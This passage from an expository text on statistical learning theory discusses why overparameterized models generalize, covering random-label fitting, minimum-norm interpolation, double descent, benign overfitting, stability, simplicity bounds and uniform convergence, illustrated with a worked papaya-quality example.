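On random labels, test accuracy is no better than guessing. A class that can fit random labels this well is too rich for an informative VC bound. Uniform stability doesn't give an informative bound either, because it is a property of the algorithm that must hold for every training set. A γ small enough to guarantee a small gap between training and test error on the true labels would also guarantee a small gap on the random labels, where the gap is actually about 0.9.

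Regularisers didn't explain the difference either. Adding a squared-norm penalty and randomly cropping the images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. With the penalty, Inception could still fit random labels, although AlexNet failed to converge on them.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The correct class is still the most likely label for each image, so the best classifier does not change. Exact fitting therefore did some harm, but much less than the theory allowed.

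Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the result less strange by pointing out that a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, behaves the same way on partly randomised CIFAR-10 labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) found that when a network has memorised bad labels, its intermediate layers support better predictions than its own outputs. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) describes how to recover some of that accuracy by editing the weights of the last layer.

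### The smallest exact fit

The theory is clearest for linear regression with more weights than examples. Ridge regression has the solution w = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy, which we can also write as

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y

because multiplying Xᵀ by XXᵀ + nλI on the right gives the same matrix as multiplying it by XᵀX + nλI on the left. With more weights than examples, XᵀX has no inverse, but XXᵀ usually does. As λ goes to zero, the second form therefore has the limit

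w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

This w fits every label, since Xw = y, and it is the shortest vector that does. Any other exact fit has the form w + v with Xv = 0. Because w is a linear combination of the training inputs, it is perpendicular to v, so the squared length of w + v is ‖w‖² + ‖v‖².

Gradient descent started from zero finds the same solution without a penalty, because each step adds a combination of training inputs and only one such combination fits all the labels. Zhang and colleagues computed this solution directly for handwritten digits, using a kernel, and got a test error of 1.2 per cent. Adding a penalty did not reduce the error.

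### Error that rises and then falls

Suppose that a papaya's quality depends equally on 30 independent measurements, each with a standard normal distribution. Together they contribute a variance of 1 to the scores, and noise adds 0.1. The learner has ten papayas and fits their scores by least squares, using only the first p measurements. When there are several exact fits, it takes the one with the smallest coefficient norm.

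The measurements it leaves out act as extra noise, so the effective noise variance is s² = 0.1 + (30 − p)/30. The expected risk under squared loss is

- 9s²/(9 − p) for p up to 8
- (p − 10)/30 + s²(p − 1)/(p − 11) for p of 12 or more

In the second formula, the first term is the part of the signal that ten examples can't reveal, and the second is the noise.

| Measurements used | Expected training error | Expected risk |
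|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 2.10 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 7.50 |
| 10 | 0 | infinite |
| 12 | 0 | 7.77 |
| 15 | 0 | 2.27 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.82 |

When a linear model is trained on ten examples with ten measurements each, there is exactly one perfect fit, and it has to reproduce all the noise in the labels. Its weights can be very large if XXᵀ is nearly singular, where X has one row of measurements per example. Adding more measurements to each example creates other ways to fit the same labels exactly, including some with much smaller weights.

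In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to this pattern in neural networks, decision trees and other methods. It is usually called double descent, because risk often falls, then rises towards the point of exact fit, and falls again beyond it. Wilson traces the effect back at least to work by Opper and others in 1989. Some of the 2019 examples are disputed. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reports that Alicia Curth and colleagues showed that the second descent disappears for several of the methods if one counts effective parameters, but that they did not examine deep networks.

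The risk can still be high after a second descent. With all 30 measurements it is 0.82, which is lower than for any smaller model in the table but well above the best possible risk of 0.10.

### When fitting the noise does little harm

Noise harms predictions less if it can spread over many unimportant directions. The original ten papayas have scores of +1 and −1, with x equal to softness minus 0.5. We now add 10,000 irrelevant readings for each fruit, all independent, with mean zero and variance 0.00001.

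The squares of any one papaya's irrelevant readings add up to about 0.1, and the lists of irrelevant readings for two different papayas are nearly perpendicular. These readings therefore add approximately 0.1 × I to XXᵀ. Ridge regression adds the same term when nλ = 0.1, so the smallest exact fit gives softness about the same slope as the 2.05 that ridge regression gives with λ = 0.01.

Ridge regression leaves errors on the ten papayas whose squares sum to 5.7. In the exact fit, the weights on the irrelevant readings cancel these errors. A fresh papaya has unrelated readings, so they add a random amount to its prediction, with a variance of only about 5.7/10,000 and a typical size of 0.024. The exact fit's risk under squared loss is about 0.736, compared with 0.730 for the best straight line. If the learner uses the sign of the prediction as a classifier, it labels all ten training papayas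 correctly, including the two untypical ones, and misclassifies about 20.6 per cent of fresh fruit, compared with the best possible rate of 20 per cent.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in general. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, the perpendicular directions in which they vary independently. Two measures of effective rank describe the directions after the first k:

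- r_k is the sum of the remaining variances divided by the largest of them.
- R_k is the square of that sum divided by the sum of the squared variances.

If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both are equal to m. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. For r₀ up to n and a fixed confidence level, the excess risk of the smallest exact fit is at most of order

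‖w*‖² v₁ √(r₀/n) + σ² (k*/n + n/R_k*)

where w* holds the best weights and σ² is the noise variance. The first term stays small if the total variance is modest, so that the implicit penalty doesn't shrink the useful weights too much. The fraction k*/n is the usual cost of estimating k* weights. The last fraction is the cost of the noise that the fit hides in the remaining directions. Bartlett and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for the noise terms, and if k* is at least a certain fraction of n, the excess risk can't fall below a constant multiple of σ².

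The risk approaches the optimum when r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_k* all go to zero. For the papayas with irrelevant readings, taking k* = 1, these ratios are about 0.22, 0.1 and 0.001. The 30 equally important measurements can never meet the conditions, because r₀ and R₀ both equal the number of measurements, which would have to be both much smaller and much larger than n.

For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, the conditions are strict. If v_k is proportional to 1/(k^a × ln(k + 1)^b), the conditions hold only when a = 1 and b > 1, so the variances must fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite. The conditions are much easier to meet if the number of directions is finite and grows faster than n.

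The proof assumes that inputs are linear mixtures of independent components without heavy tails, and that the best predictor is linear. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to exact fits that are smallest in other norms. For these fits, Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can lead to very different results, even when the norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

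### Where the instability goes

Suppose the newcomer changes the label of the softest papaya from +1 to −1. The prediction for that stored papaya also moves from +1 to −1. The slope drops from 2.05 to 1.08, so the prediction for a fresh papaya of the same softness moves by only about 0.44, as it would under ridge regression.

The exact fit is about as stable as a penalised one at new points, but as unstable as possible at its training points. Uniform stability requires stability at both, so it fails. The training error is zero, so the gap between it and the risk equals the risk itself, 0.736. A guarantee that the risk is close to the optimum has to come from something other than a bound on this gap, such as the distribution of the inputs.

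*Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, separates such a predictor into a simple part that is useful for prediction and a spiky part that fits the noise. For the papayas, the simple part is the slope and the spiky part is the sum over the irrelevant readings.

### Does leave-one-out stability explain it?

In *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability*, Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020) try to explain why exact fits can predict well, using a form of leave-one-out stability. For ERM, this form equals pointwise hypothesis stability, which bounds the expected excess risk with n − 1 examples. They derive an upper bound on this stability for kernel methods that fit the data exactly, and show that the exact fit with the smallest norm minimises the bound. They conclude that this fit has the lowest test error of all exact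 fits.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because minimising an upper bound on a quantity need not minimise the quantity. The paper's own simulation contains a counterexample. It uses 1,000 normally distributed features, 200 examples and labels that are an exact linear function of the features, so the true weights fit every example and have zero test error. The smallest fit recovers on average only a fifth of the squared length of the true weights, so its expected test error is 80 per cent of the error from always predicting zero. It does beat the alternatives tested in the paper, which add a further component to the smallest fit, and test error rises with the length of that component.

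Noise causes a second difficulty. An exact fit has ℓ(f, zᵢ) = 0, so its pointwise hypothesis stability is E[R(f₋ᵢ)]. The stability argument then gives only the bound that the excess risk is at most the risk, which is true of any predictor. When the labels are noisy, this bound can never show that the excess risk is close to zero.

The explicit bound is weaker still. In the linear case it is C₁β₁ + C₂β₂, where C₁ and C₂ are constants and

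β₂ = E[‖X⁺‖² × ‖y‖²]

Here ‖X⁺‖ is 1 divided by the smallest singular value of X. If all inputs have length at most 1, the smallest singular value is also at most 1, so β₂ is at least E‖y‖², which is n times the average squared label. A learner that ignores its data and always predicts zero has a risk equal to the average squared label. For large n, the bound is therefore worse than that risk, and it increases with n.

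The bound does reproduce the peak of double descent. When there are about as many features as examples, the smallest singular value is close to zero and the bound becomes very large, as does the risk in the papaya table.

### Simple solutions

One explanation for the success of large networks is that training favours simple solutions among the many that fit. Wilson proposes a flexible class with a soft preference for simplicity, and uses an old bound to make this precise. Before seeing the data, give each predictor f in a countable class a weight P(f), with weights that add up to at most 1. For losses between 0 and 1, every f then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

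R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

If P(f) is about 2⁻ᵇ for a predictor described in b bits, a predictor that compresses well has a small gap, however large the class. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who used a related bound to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. For the formula above to give the same figure, a predictor with zero training error would need a description of about 4,000 bits.

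Such a bound can distinguish true labels from random ones. A predictor that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits to describe on average, and the bound then exceeds 1. Wilson sees this as an answer to Zhang and colleagues, who had found no formal measure by which large networks are simple.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that simplicity explains less here than it seems to. In the classical theory, a small hypothesis class guarantees a small gap between training and test error under every distribution. They know of no comparable theorem for single predictors, and which predictors count as simple depends on the language used to describe them. A small norm is also an unreliable guide to how well a model predicts. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the handwritten digits, the norm of the minimum-norm fit rose from 220 to 390 while its test error halved.

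*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 18. A function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which predicts 0 at x = 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three points and predicts 9. There are 361 straight lines and 361 cubics that begin with x³ − 4x², so the size of the class gives no reason to prefer the line. Past experience cannot supply the first preference either, because learning from past problems is itself a learning problem and needs a preference of its own.

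Wilson's bound is still valid, and a figure such as 16.6 per cent needs no assumption that the world is simple. But the bound does not explain why networks trained on real photographs compress so well. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes a similar point about its own bounds, which are small only if the preference matches the data. In addition, when a model fits noisy labels exactly, no bound on the gap can be lower than the noise level.

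### Typical solutions

Another explanation is that most networks that fit the training data may predict well, so the choice of training algorithm matters little. The best evidence comes from 2022 experiments in which Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until a network fit the data. On the small problems where this is feasible, such networks predicted about as well as those trained by SGD.

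A short calculation shows how this could work when labels have no noise:

1. Let q be the probability that a random draw of weights gives a network that computes the true function. Such a network fits every training set.
2. A network with risk above ε fits all n examples with probability at most exp(−εn).
3. Among the networks that fit, the share with risk above ε is therefore at most exp(−εn)/q on average.

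Even when q is as small as exp(−1,000), with 50,000 examples fewer than one in 10²¹ of the networks that fit have a risk above 0.021, on average over training sets. It remains to show that q isn't even smaller, usually by proving that if one good small network exists, so do many good large ones. *Deep lifts* (2026) extends this approach to networks with continuous weights, including cases where an adversary has changed some of the training labels by a limited amount. The changed labels make the proof harder because a network must disagree with the true function on those examples and still agree with it elsewhere.

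The explanation does not carry over to every model. In the simulation by Rangamani and colleagues, the fit with the smallest norm does better than nearby fits with larger norms, so in linear regression it matters which fit the algorithm selects. Burla and Livni give a more extreme example, a convex problem in which every near-minimiser fails. Neither result is about neural networks, where the number of good and bad solutions depends on the architecture and the data.

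### Whether general bounds can be enough

Some critics doubt that uniform convergence can explain these models, even when it is applied only to the predictors that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks on handwritten digits and found that test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43), while two well-known bounds grew at least like n^0.68. The bounds depend on the size of the weights, which increased with the amount of data.

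They also constructed a linear classifier for which uniform convergence provably fails. Each input has a short signal part, which determines the label, and a long noise part with D components and a squared length of about 32. The learner takes one gradient step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The margin on any example is then the sum of two contributions:

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Margin |
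|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Fresh | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| In the training set, with its noise part reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

With 1,000 examples and D = 1,000,000, the noise contribution on a fresh example has a standard deviation of about 1, so errors are very rare. But the classifier misclassifies every training example when its noise is reversed. The reversed set is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence requires a classifier's error on every typical sample, including the reversed set, to be close to its risk, so even the tightest such bound is close to 1.

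*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) responds to Nagarajan and Kolter's argument in the case of linear regression. It considers only predictors that fit the training set exactly and have a limited norm, and uses a bound on that norm to derive guarantees like those of Bartlett and colleagues. These guarantees don't have to cover samples on which the predictor makes errors, such as the reversed set. Nagarajan and Kolter had noted that their argument applies to two-sided bounds, which also limit how far training error can exceed the risk.

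They suggested stability as a promising alternative, but the obstacles already described apply when a model fits noisy labels exactly. Hypothesis stability can still hold, and the leave-one-out estimate it supports can show that a particular fit predicts well, but it doesn't explain why.

*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) proves that bounds of a common type must sometimes be very loose for the exact fit with the smallest norm. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for models with far more parameters than training examples, a bound with no assumptions about the distribution or the algorithm can't be tight in every case. It recommends specifying the distributions or algorithms for which each new bound is tight. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues specifies both the algorithm and the input variances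 for which that algorithm's risk is close to the optimum.
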